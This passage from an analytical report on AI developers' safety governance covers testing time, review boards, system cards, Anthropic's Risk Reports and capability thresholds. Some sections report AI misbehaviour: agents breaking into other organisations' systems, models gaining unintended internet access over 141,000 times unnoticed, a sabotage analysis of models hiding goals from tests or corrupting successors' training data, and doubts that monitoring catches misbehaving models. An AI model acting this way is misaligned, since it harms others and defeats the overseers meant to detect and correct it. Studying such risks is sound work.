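More people now test models, and their methods are better, but several reports suggest that they have far less time. OpenAI launched GPT-4 about seven months after its training ended, and said it had spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about one week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

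According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving evaluators only days to test a new model, sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless" and thought the company should be growing more cautious. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out rules for testing, but citing it does not show whether a few days are enough to follow them.

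The figures are not fully comparable, because OpenAI's six months covered all its safety work on GPT-4, while the *Financial Times* counted the time evaluators had with a model. Even for GPT-4, the released version got little testing of its own. The only date OpenAI gave for its internal adversarial testing of that version was 10 March 2023, four days before the launch. Each tester's 10 to 40 hours would also have fitted into a single week.

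The longer schedule gave OpenAI time to test, repair the model and test again. Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that GPT-4's answers became considerably safer over the months they worked on it. A few days may be enough to find a fault but hardly enough to retrain the model and check the result. Ahmad and colleagues explain that starting earlier is only a partial remedy, because early versions are harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do, and testers who have only an early version cannot check the final safeguards.

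Automation makes up for some of the lost time, since a computer can run thousands of saved attacks against a new version overnight. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes using one model to generate goals for an attacker and training another to achieve them, with rewards for attacks that worked and for attacks unlike earlier ones. OpenAI needed the second reward because automated attackers tend to repeat known attacks or produce new ones that fail. It also expected that people would need more expertise to judge the answers of more capable models. Automation can therefore shorten the search for known faults, but it helps less with unfamiliar ones, and experts such as chemists still need time to assess a model's answers.

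The comparison is therefore rough, and the reports from 2024 and 2025 rely largely on unnamed insiders. But OpenAI's published replies did not include its own figure for testing time, which it could have given if it had only become more efficient. The available evidence suggests that testing time fell, a loss to weigh against the improvements in method.

A longer interval is still possible. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its official release to partners, though those weeks included much besides testing and Anthropic was not rushing to sell the model.

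### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly endorsed the idea. At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promise is voluntary (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

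In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

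The tests also have weaknesses that better access would not fix. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to groups of agents working together. Evaluators inside a company could at least watch how its models behave in everyday work, which might help with the problem Mallen described.

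In October, developers and evaluators had also not settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see and whom they would report to. For GPT-4, OpenAI had chosen and paid the testers, decided which versions they could use, and received their findings. On the fourth feature, the outside check, testing has gone furthest beyond the baseline, because METR and two governments have seen models and systems that the public has not. But they have seen them by invitation, and even an embedded evaluator would still need the company's permission if the company could end the contract.

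## Internal review boards

Outside testers can report that a model is dangerous, but someone inside the company has to decide how to respond. By September 2023, Google, DeepMind and Microsoft each had standing bodies for such decisions, and Microsoft shared another with OpenAI. On paper, the shared board could refuse a release, a power that some of the bodies created since then lack.

### Google's reviews and DeepMind's council

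Google bases its reviews on the AI Principles it introduced in 2018. Google DeepMind (2023) told the British government that the principles list seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that Google would not build: weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technology that violates international law or human rights, and technology likely to cause overall harm. Google could still build the last kind if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

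At Google, a central team reviewed the ethics of new AI before launch, with help from in-house specialists in security, privacy, human rights and the social sciences. Google had also set up a Responsible AI Council, which included senior executives, for novel and high-risk questions.

DeepMind's own process started earlier in a model's development. When researchers proposed to build or update a model, a dedicated team checked whether it might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, that team and the developers wrote a standard assessment of the risks, benefits and planned safeguards, and revised it as the work went on. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of senior leaders from across the company, then reviewed the assessment and test results and recommended whether to continue developing or deploying the model, and on what conditions.

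So at least one leading developer had a body that considered whether to continue building a model, and not only whether to release it, before the developer had a safety framework. It is less clear how long the body had been doing this. Google DeepMind said in October 2023 that the council had been meeting regularly for more than five years, so its history includes the review committee DeepMind had before Google merged it with another research group. But this description of the council's work dates from five weeks after the RSP, and it does not show what the committee did with a model in 2018.

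The council could recommend a halt, but apparently someone else had to order one. Google DeepMind's example of the council's influence was SynthID, a watermarking tool the council had helped bring about, which added a safeguard but did not stop a project. Google did withhold the image generator Imagen in 2022, and its reviews may have contributed to that decision.

The council still exists, and its role is still advisory. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes it as "our longstanding internal review group" and lists Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, as its co-chairs. An AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, works with it on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems with very broad abilities.

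### Microsoft's hierarchy

According to Microsoft (2023), the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, chaired its Responsible AI Council, whose members came from research, engineering and policy. Below the council, each product group had its own responsible-AI leads, who worked with the group's vice-presidents and a central Office of Responsible AI. Smith and Scott were presumably senior enough to stop a product, but they also ran the business that stopping it would hurt, so the council had little independence.

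Microsoft's AI Red Team, founded in 2018, was further removed from the people whose work it tested, because it was not part of any product group. In October 2023, the company was still setting up processes to ensure that the team tested every generative AI product classed as high-risk.

Microsoft also reviewed particular applications that it considered sensitive. It told the British government that these reviews had taught it the importance of giving customers context about AI systems. This lesson concerns disclosure and does not show whether any review ended in a refusal.

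### How the Deployment Safety Board worked

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI, partners since 2019, established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Until then, OpenAI had decided on its own when to release models such as GPT-2. Microsoft said the two companies had foreseen the need for a thorough safety and alignment review before release, well ahead of any regulation requiring one.

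The companies first agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared a detailed file for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including adversarial tests and, where appropriate, third-party evaluations. The review also included finding out what the model could do. Afterwards, Microsoft ran a separate safety review of the finished product, since a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks.

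OpenAI told the British government that the DSB approved decisions "by either party" to deploy models above "a certain capability threshold". The board did not cover earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain size. OpenAI thought it had some features of a scaling policy because it concentrated on the most capable systems, strongly emphasized adversarial testing and explicitly considered alignment. Its capability threshold also predated the RSP by two years, though OpenAI did not specify the threshold in its description, whereas the later frameworks publish theirs. Nor did OpenAI's description include the board's members or a rule for settling disagreements between the two companies.

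The companies' accounts of what the board reviewed seem to conflict. OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment". Microsoft, answering the same request in the same month, wrote that the review process had covered "several frontier models, including GPT-4". Both can be true if the other models came after GPT-4, or if Microsoft counted versions of GPT-4 separately. On either reading, although the processes may date from 2021, the board probably had nothing to review for some time after that, because OpenAI did not finish training GPT-4 until August 2022.

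If GPT-4 was the first model to qualify, the weaker model behind ChatGPT presumably did not, so ChatGPT could launch in November 2022 without the DSB's approval. A capability threshold will miss a release that matters because of how many people use it. Fortune (2024) reported that former director Helen Toner said OpenAI's board of directors had no warning of the ChatGPT launch.

### The India test

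In 2022 Microsoft reportedly gave users in India GPT-4 through its search engine, Bing, without telling them and without the DSB's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the episode in a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their account. OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a directors' meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the matter had been "kind of completely ignored".

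Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told the *New York Times* that GPT-4 was not involved, but the company has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Whether it had approval remains in question. According to the *New Yorker* and an extract from a book by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, it did not. The summary of that extract in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that Altman failed to tell the directors.

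Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test, but also that OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. Perhaps the staff who dealt with Microsoft knew and the directors did not, which would match what happened to McCauley.

In October 2023 Microsoft told the British government that GPT-4 had gone through the joint review. This could be true of the main release without covering the model's use in India. Microsoft describes the launch of Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, as starting with extensive red-teaming alongside OpenAI, followed by a limited preview.

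The episode was a failure of enforcement. It is not evidence about the quality of the DSB's judgement, because Microsoft went ahead without its approval. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models to anyone except Microsoft, which also supplied the supercomputers OpenAI used to develop them. If Microsoft already had GPT-4's weights in 2022, OpenAI had no technical means of stopping the test, whereas it could cut off an API customer who broke its rules. In that case, the DSB's control over the test depended on Microsoft's willingness to ask for approval.

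### What the directors were told

OpenAI's directors seem to have relied heavily on Altman to tell them what the DSB had decided, and he was apparently not always right. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told them in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

Another dispute, over whether a model had to go through review at all, came up in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), she said "no" when asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, claimed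 that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati's and Molo's claims probably concern the same release.

Former director Toner said in 2024 that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". McCauley, another former director, whose video deposition the jury watched, said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

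None of these people is neutral. McCauley voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and has that decision to defend, and Murati and Musk now run other AI companies. Still, Murati was under oath and described a conversation she took part in, so her evidence should count for more than a director's memory of something learned later. Some of this could also be honest confusion. For example, if the DSB had approved two of the three enhancements with conditions, one person might have called them approved and another might not. All of this concerns what Altman told his colleagues and does not show that the features or the model were dangerous.

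The reported replies barely address, and do not settle, whether the review took place. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, assumed that Molo could prove the conduct he alleged, and said that no board should accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, and emphasised that the nonprofit parent's stake in OpenAI was worth an estimated $200 billion. According to Tech Brew, Altman said in the *New Yorker* investigation that his "vibes" were at odds with much traditional thinking about AI safety, which describes his outlook but does not answer the allegation.

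### OpenAI's new bodies

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 but failed to persuade the company's executives and employees that he should go, and he soon returned. McCauley and others left the board. A month later the company published the Preparedness Framework, which gave the directors, several of them new, a formal part in safety decisions.

Tong reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, that an advisory group would review safety reports and send them to OpenAI's executives and directors. The executives would make the decisions, and the directors could reverse them. The group became the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, it evaluates risk levels, thresholds and safeguards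 and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

In May 2024 OpenAI added a Safety and Security Committee to its board of directors. Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* that it would advise the directors on the risks of powerful AI. By February 2025 OpenAI was describing a stronger committee that oversees major model releases and can delay one until the company has resolved the safety concerns.

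| | Deployment Safety Board | OpenAI's own bodies by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions it covers | Deployment only | Further development and deployment |
| Whose bodies they are | Microsoft's and OpenAI's jointly | OpenAI's alone |
| Who decides | The board approves or does not | Executives, on the advisory group's recommendation |
| Who can stop a release | The board, if the companies ask it | The directors, by reversing the decision; their committee, by delaying the release |
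| How the directors find out | From Altman, in the disputed case of the enhancements | From safety reports sent to them |

The last row shows the biggest improvement. If the reviewers' reports also go to the directors, the directors do not have to rely on the chief executive alone to learn what the reviewers concluded. OpenAI had said that lessons from the DSB's review of GPT-4 would inform the framework but did not say which lessons, so it is hard to tell whether the new reporting line was a response to the events of 2022.

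The Safety Advisory Group is weaker than the DSB. A company was supposed to wait for the DSB's approval before launching, but the advisory group only makes recommendations, which executives may override unless the directors step in. The group did not simply replace the DSB, since in October 2023 OpenAI expected the DSB and the framework to coexist and wrote that the role of each might evolve.

Directors could presumably have reversed a decision to release a model even before the framework, since they could dismiss the chief executive. But they first had to know that there was a model to hold back, and by Toner and McCauley's account they often didn't. The framework gives them the reports and an acknowledged right to intervene in a single release. Without that, a director who distrusted the chief executive had few options short of trying to remove him, and the attempt to do so in November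 2023 went badly.

A right to intervene matters little if the directors are unlikely to use it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified at the trial that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. According to Tech Brew's summary, the *New Yorker* reported that Altman's allies now filled the board. Who counts as an ally is partly a matter of opinion, since a director can get on well with a chief executive and still vote against him. Directors also depend on staff to find problems, and Campbell testified that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was going to dissolve her team.

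### Anthropic's officer and Google DeepMind's plan

In May 2024 Anthropic said that staff could now report concerns about how it was following the RSP, anonymously if they wished. These reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic was also sending the results of its dangerous-capability tests to all employees, its directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors.

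Anthropic had a separate team look for faults in its safety work. For Claude 3 Opus, an early 2024 model, this team commented on whether the testers might have failed to bring out all of the model's capabilities. The directors received those comments, and the US Commerce Department received a summary. This practice is useful because people who have to approve a model should see the case against the test results as well as the results.

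A review board by itself sees only what teams submit to it. The reporting channel helps because employees can use it to report that a team has skipped the review altogether, as Microsoft reportedly did in India. The channel works less well for complaints about the officer's own decisions, since the officer receives them.

Google DeepMind was considering a different change in October 2023. Under a scheme it called exploratory, each frontier model would get a risk category before training, based on its expected performance, and the category would determine its safeguards. A team that wanted lighter safeguards would have to apply to an expert committee, which would review the evaluations and red-teaming before agreeing. This would shift the burden from the Responsibility and Safety Council, which had to find a reason to recommend stopping or changing a project, to the developers, who would have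 to justify relaxing the safeguards. That is a much better default when the evidence is poor. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far the company has moved in that direction.

### Who has actually delayed a release?

In June 2026 the White House demanded that OpenAI delay its next flagship model, GPT-5.6. Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview period. This gave the government roughly the power over customers' access that the DSB was supposed to have over OpenAI's models.

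Anthropic presented both its restriction of Mythos Preview and the later postponement of its next training run as company decisions, so neither is a good example of a reviewer overruling colleagues who wanted to go ahead.

The number of refusals is also a poor measure of whether a review works. If a board reviews ten models in a year and approves all ten, it may be a rubber stamp, or the teams may have fixed four of the models beforehand because they expected it to object. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, but the companies could help by publishing how many models each body reviewed, how many it sent back and how often executives went against its advice. These numbers would be of little use to an attacker.

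### Extension at OpenAI, continuation at Google DeepMind

OpenAI's arrangements extend the DSB. People inside the company still examine a model's risks before its release, but the review now starts during development, and the directors have a defined role in it. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council advised on development and deployment before the company had a framework, and it still does. The AGI Safety Council seems to extend that work to more extreme risks.

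Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy is new. It could not have existed before the policy did, and it has no obvious counterpart among the earlier review bodies at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The job of Responsible Scaling Officer is new for the same reason, although other companies already had senior staff in charge of responsible AI.

Unlike the DSB, OpenAI's new bodies do not require another company to agree before OpenAI releases its most capable models. Under the DSB, Microsoft had to agree, and it had its own lawyers and its own reputation to protect, although it had also invested in OpenAI and wanted the models for its own products. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's employees, and the people who can overrule the executives are OpenAI's own directors.

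## Public reports on models and risks

Outsiders rarely learn what a review board decided, so they rely on what the company publishes about a model. OpenAI issued a short information sheet with GPT-2 in 2019 and a much longer report with GPT-4 in March 2023. Under the frameworks, developers began to state in these reports how dangerous they judged each model to be. In 2026 Anthropic added a second kind of report that assesses the risks from all its models together.

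### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted every trained model to come with a page or two on its purpose, training data and performance. They also wanted developers to stop relying on averages. In one of their examples, a smile detector made many more false detections on older men than on other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

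OpenAI followed this pattern in its card for GPT-2. It named AI researchers and practitioners as the main intended users and explained that the training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The company did not support uses that required the generated text to be true, because the model could not distinguish fact from fiction. OpenAI discussed deliberate misuse mostly in separate reports on the staged release.

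OpenAI published a system card for DALL-E 2 in April 2022. The "system" was the model together with the filters, rules and access limits around it, so the card also described how OpenAI screened training images and prompts and who could use the preview. OpenAI included some awkward findings, for example that its first attempt to remove sexual images from the training data had made the model generate fewer pictures of women.

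The GPT-4 system card covered about a dozen kinds of harm, from invented facts to help with weapons, and often compared an early version's answers with those of the released version. But OpenAI withheld the model's size and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety. The GPT-2 model card had given more detail about training data.

OpenAI counted these as its only two system cards before the White House commitments of July 2023. It said the cards were meant to inform readers about what affects a system's behaviour, especially where that matters for responsible use. In the following months it published cards for DALL-E 3 and for GPT-4's ability to interpret images, so it was issuing them regularly before it had a framework.

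### Risk levels, and cards that came late or not at all

The GPT-4 card listed many dangers but did not rate how serious each one was. The Preparedness Framework supplied a scale, which OpenAI used in the GPT-4o card of August 2024 to rate the model low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and medium for persuasion. The medium rating was borderline. OpenAI explained that political texts written by the model were no more persuasive overall than texts written by people, but were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

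An outsider can dispute a rating like that, arguing that three wins out of twelve were chance or that they were on the three topics that matter most. A critic of the GPT-4 card could only object that OpenAI had taken some danger too lightly, and could not say which judgement was wrong.

But OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May, nearly three months before it published the card. Two more lapses followed in the spring of 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its model card 22 days later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Despite the experimental label, anyone could use the model for free within a week.

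OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. This is a defensible reading of what OpenAI had promised, because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already released, and OpenAI was already selling stronger reasoning models. But this reading let OpenAI decide which of its products needed a report. Anthropic tested GPT-4.1 that summer and found that it cooperated too readily with misuse, which customers would have wanted to know when the model launched.

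The companies may have run the tests, but having a framework did not guarantee a report on the day of release, when people deciding whether to use a model most need one. From January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model.

System cards extend earlier practice. Before the frameworks, OpenAI was already publishing them voluntarily, with the same timing and much the same subjects. The frameworks added a standard of rating each tracked danger and giving reasons for the rating. That gain has to be weighed against reduced openness about training data.

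### The ASL-3 safeguards report

Anthropic introduced two further documents in version 2.0 of its RSP, in October 2024. A Capability Report collects the evidence on how close a model is to a threshold, and a Safeguards Report explains whether the protections are adequate. These were mainly for the people making the decision, with overviews for the public.

Anthropic also published a list of the ways it had fallen short of its own policy during the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Readers could not check that judgment, but without a published policy there would have been no public standard against which to report the lapses.

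When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it wrote the ASL-3 safeguards report to show its board and the public why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found writing it useful in itself, because staff had to gather information from many parts of the company and could then see where their case was weakest.

He also noticed that after publication, when colleagues discussed changing the classifiers or exempting a customer from them, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update of the report. He thinks this discourages changes that increase risk while still allowing those with a good reason. This is one insider's impression, and he gives no example of a change that was prevented this way. Still, the pressure takes almost no effort to maintain, and people plausibly avoid decisions they would be embarrassed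 to describe.

The current RSP makes that practice mandatory. Anthropic must keep its safeguards consistent with what its latest report describes, or track and report any noteworthy departure.

### How a Risk Report differs from a system card

Anthropic called the May 2025 document a "proto-Risk Report". In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic produced a second trial report, which assessed the risk that the company's deployed models might act on harmful aims of their own. They described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations. Version 3.0 of the RSP then required regular Risk Reports, and Anthropic published the first one alongside it in February 2026.

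Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out how the new document goes beyond the company's system cards. Together with the rules in the RSP, the differences are these:

| | Anthropic's system cards | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| When one appears | With each new model | Every three to six months |
| What it covers | The model being released | All public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks |
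| Main subject | What the model can do and how it behaves | How those abilities and the company's safeguards combine |
| Conclusion | Findings about the model | A level of risk for each danger, and whether the benefits justify it |
| Outside review | Not required by the RSP | Required in some cases |

The February report covers four risks. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risk of sabotage by its own models, and of help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk of help with new kinds of these weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

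The sabotage chapter shows how Anthropic reaches a rating. Anthropic first argues that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, probably has no consistent dangerous goals. It then argues that the model is not good enough at deception to have hidden such goals from the tests behind that conclusion. After describing its internal monitoring, Anthropic works through eight ways sabotage could still lead to catastrophe, such as a model corrupting its successors' training data. A reader who rejects one step can see which parts of the conclusion depend on it.

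For each danger, Anthropic also considers how much risk its models add to that already posed by other developers' models, and how much risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with weak filters, releasing another may add little danger even though the total is high. A company that reported only the added risk could therefore call itself safe even if the industry as a whole was very unsafe.

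The four dangers do not include cyberattacks, although they were the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), calls the omission odd. Readers looking for Anthropic's assessment of a model's hacking abilities still have to consult the model's system card.

### The correction of August 2026

The second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covered the period up to 15 July. It discussed two models that Anthropic had never released. One of them, Model 2, was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to use it only internally. A document tied to public releases might never have mentioned Model 2.

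The report also disclosed a serious gap in the ASL-3 safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the biological classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, often without checks that would have stopped even an attacker with modest resources. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review.

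Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to go back through the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring, provided the model flagged the right conversations out of 133 million exchanges.

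Anthropic then revised its February rating and now judges that the risk during the period had been low, one step worse than it had published. The February report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. This case shows the limit of the pressure Karnofsky described. Having to explain a change can discourage someone from weakening a safeguard on purpose, but here nobody proposed a change, and for eleven months apparently nobody who could have corrected the report knew about the gap.

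Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misaligned behaviour from very low to low, after several incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating but wanted to allow for uncertainty. thezvi agreed with the higher rating and doubted that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model as reliably as the company assumed in its report. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

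Anthropic probably would not have volunteered this much in its Risk Reports if it wanted only to look safe. thezvi, who had expected little from the reports, admitted being wrong about them, assuming Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. That assumption is hard to test. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal messages, documents and code, and published the model's criticisms. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published a less specific account.

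### Outside review so far

The RSP requires outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to demand a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The Trust had not asked for a review when the August report appeared.

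Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved in a review may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers see the report with only legally necessary redactions. They may publish whatever they conclude, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential details.

Reviews have appeared without any of these triggers, including the two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports. For the second review, METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of the report. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the first Risk Report's chapter on automated research.

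METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report had shown it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the chapter did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

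METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had considered only the evidence in the report. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The support for the rating therefore came partly from information that Anthropic did not have when it wrote the report, whereas a company deciding whether to continue needs an argument that is good enough when it makes the decision.

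The review led to changes, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text and published a second assessment based on the planned revisions. But the review was also slow. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), neither the report nor the review applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since late February. Later in 2026, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* noted that METR had questioned a Risk Report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

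An external review of Anthropic's next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, may be mandatory. Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research appears to satisfy the first of the two conditions for requiring a review. If Anthropic also redacts the report heavily, an outsider would have to review all of it. Whether the first condition is met is debatable because the policy refers to a model that crosses the threshold, while Anthropic based its declaration on its overall rate of progress.

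Risk Reports regularly assess all of a developer's models, including those only its staff can use. No developer is known to have published such an assessment before September 2023, though Risk Reports reuse much of what is in system cards, and the GPT-4 card had already described safeguards as well as dangers. So far only Anthropic seems to publish them. In August, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

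## Capability thresholds set in advance

A published risk rating shows outsiders how dangerous a developer thinks its model is, but it constrains the developer only if the developer has said beforehand what it will do at each rating. Safety frameworks use capability thresholds to link ratings to actions. Microsoft and OpenAI had already agreed on capability thresholds for their Deployment Safety Board (DSB), so what the frameworks added depends on what a threshold obliges a company to do.

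### Review, safeguards or a stop

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can talk a biology student through making a known pathogen. The company's duty depends on what kind of threshold it has set at that level of ability:

- a review threshold obliges it to examine the model before going further, and leaves the outcome to the reviewers;
- a safeguard threshold obliges it to have particular protections in place, such as a filter on biology questions and stronger security for the weights;
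- a stop threshold forbids it to release the model, or to develop it further, while the danger remains at that level.

A safeguard threshold is an if-then commitment that requires certain safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a given level. It is easy to confuse with a stop threshold because it can also halt a release temporarily, while a company without the safeguards puts them in place. A company that has already prepared them can cross a safeguard threshold without delay. Preparation alone is not enough to pass a stop threshold, which also requires the danger itself to be reduced.

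The joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had thresholds that Microsoft said "act as a trigger to review models". Neither company named any safeguard required for models above those thresholds, and no published rule required the board to refuse approval because of a particular finding.

### The forerunners of 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) appeared four months before the first framework and set out much of the reasoning behind it. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if the model's abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that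 it pursued harmful aims of its own. A model can therefore count as highly dangerous even if it has behaved well so far.

Shevlane and colleagues also wanted "sufficiently concerning" test results to delay a planned training run or pause one under way, while the developer studied the problem, changed its methods or settled for a smaller model. But if a developer decides what counts as "sufficiently concerning" only after seeing the results, it can always conclude that they don't qualify.

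METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed settling that question in advance. The proposal appeared a week after Anthropic's policy, which had already drawn on the idea. A good policy, in METR's view, covers five things:

- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to continue;
- protections, meaning the safeguards on which safety currently depends;
- evaluation, meaning how the company will catch early warning signs;
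- response, meaning what it will do if a model passes the limits before the protections are ready;
- accountability, meaning how others can tell whether it is keeping its word.

METR gave the example of a model that could guide would-be terrorists through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would need to make sure that users could not get such help and that nobody could steal the weights. A company that failed to block such help should not deploy the model, even internally. A company that failed to prevent theft should secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security improved.

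METR hoped such policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. The two groups disagree about how soon dangerous abilities will appear, but they can still agree on what to do when a test finds one. METR added the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" and warned that the science was very new. Tests might miss the early signs or constantly raise false alarms.

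The three companies did not develop their frameworks independently. Paul Christiano of ARC was an author of the May paper, and METR credits him with many of the ideas in its own proposal. Three other authors of the paper, Lewis Ho, Sebastian Farquhar and Allan Dafoe, later worked on Google DeepMind's framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes OpenAI's framework as structurally similar to METR's outline. The companies' shared choice of capability thresholds is therefore weak evidence that thresholds are the best approach.

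### How the first editions worded their thresholds

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the threshold | ASL-3 | High and Critical, in each of four risk categories | Seven "Critical Capability Levels" in four areas |
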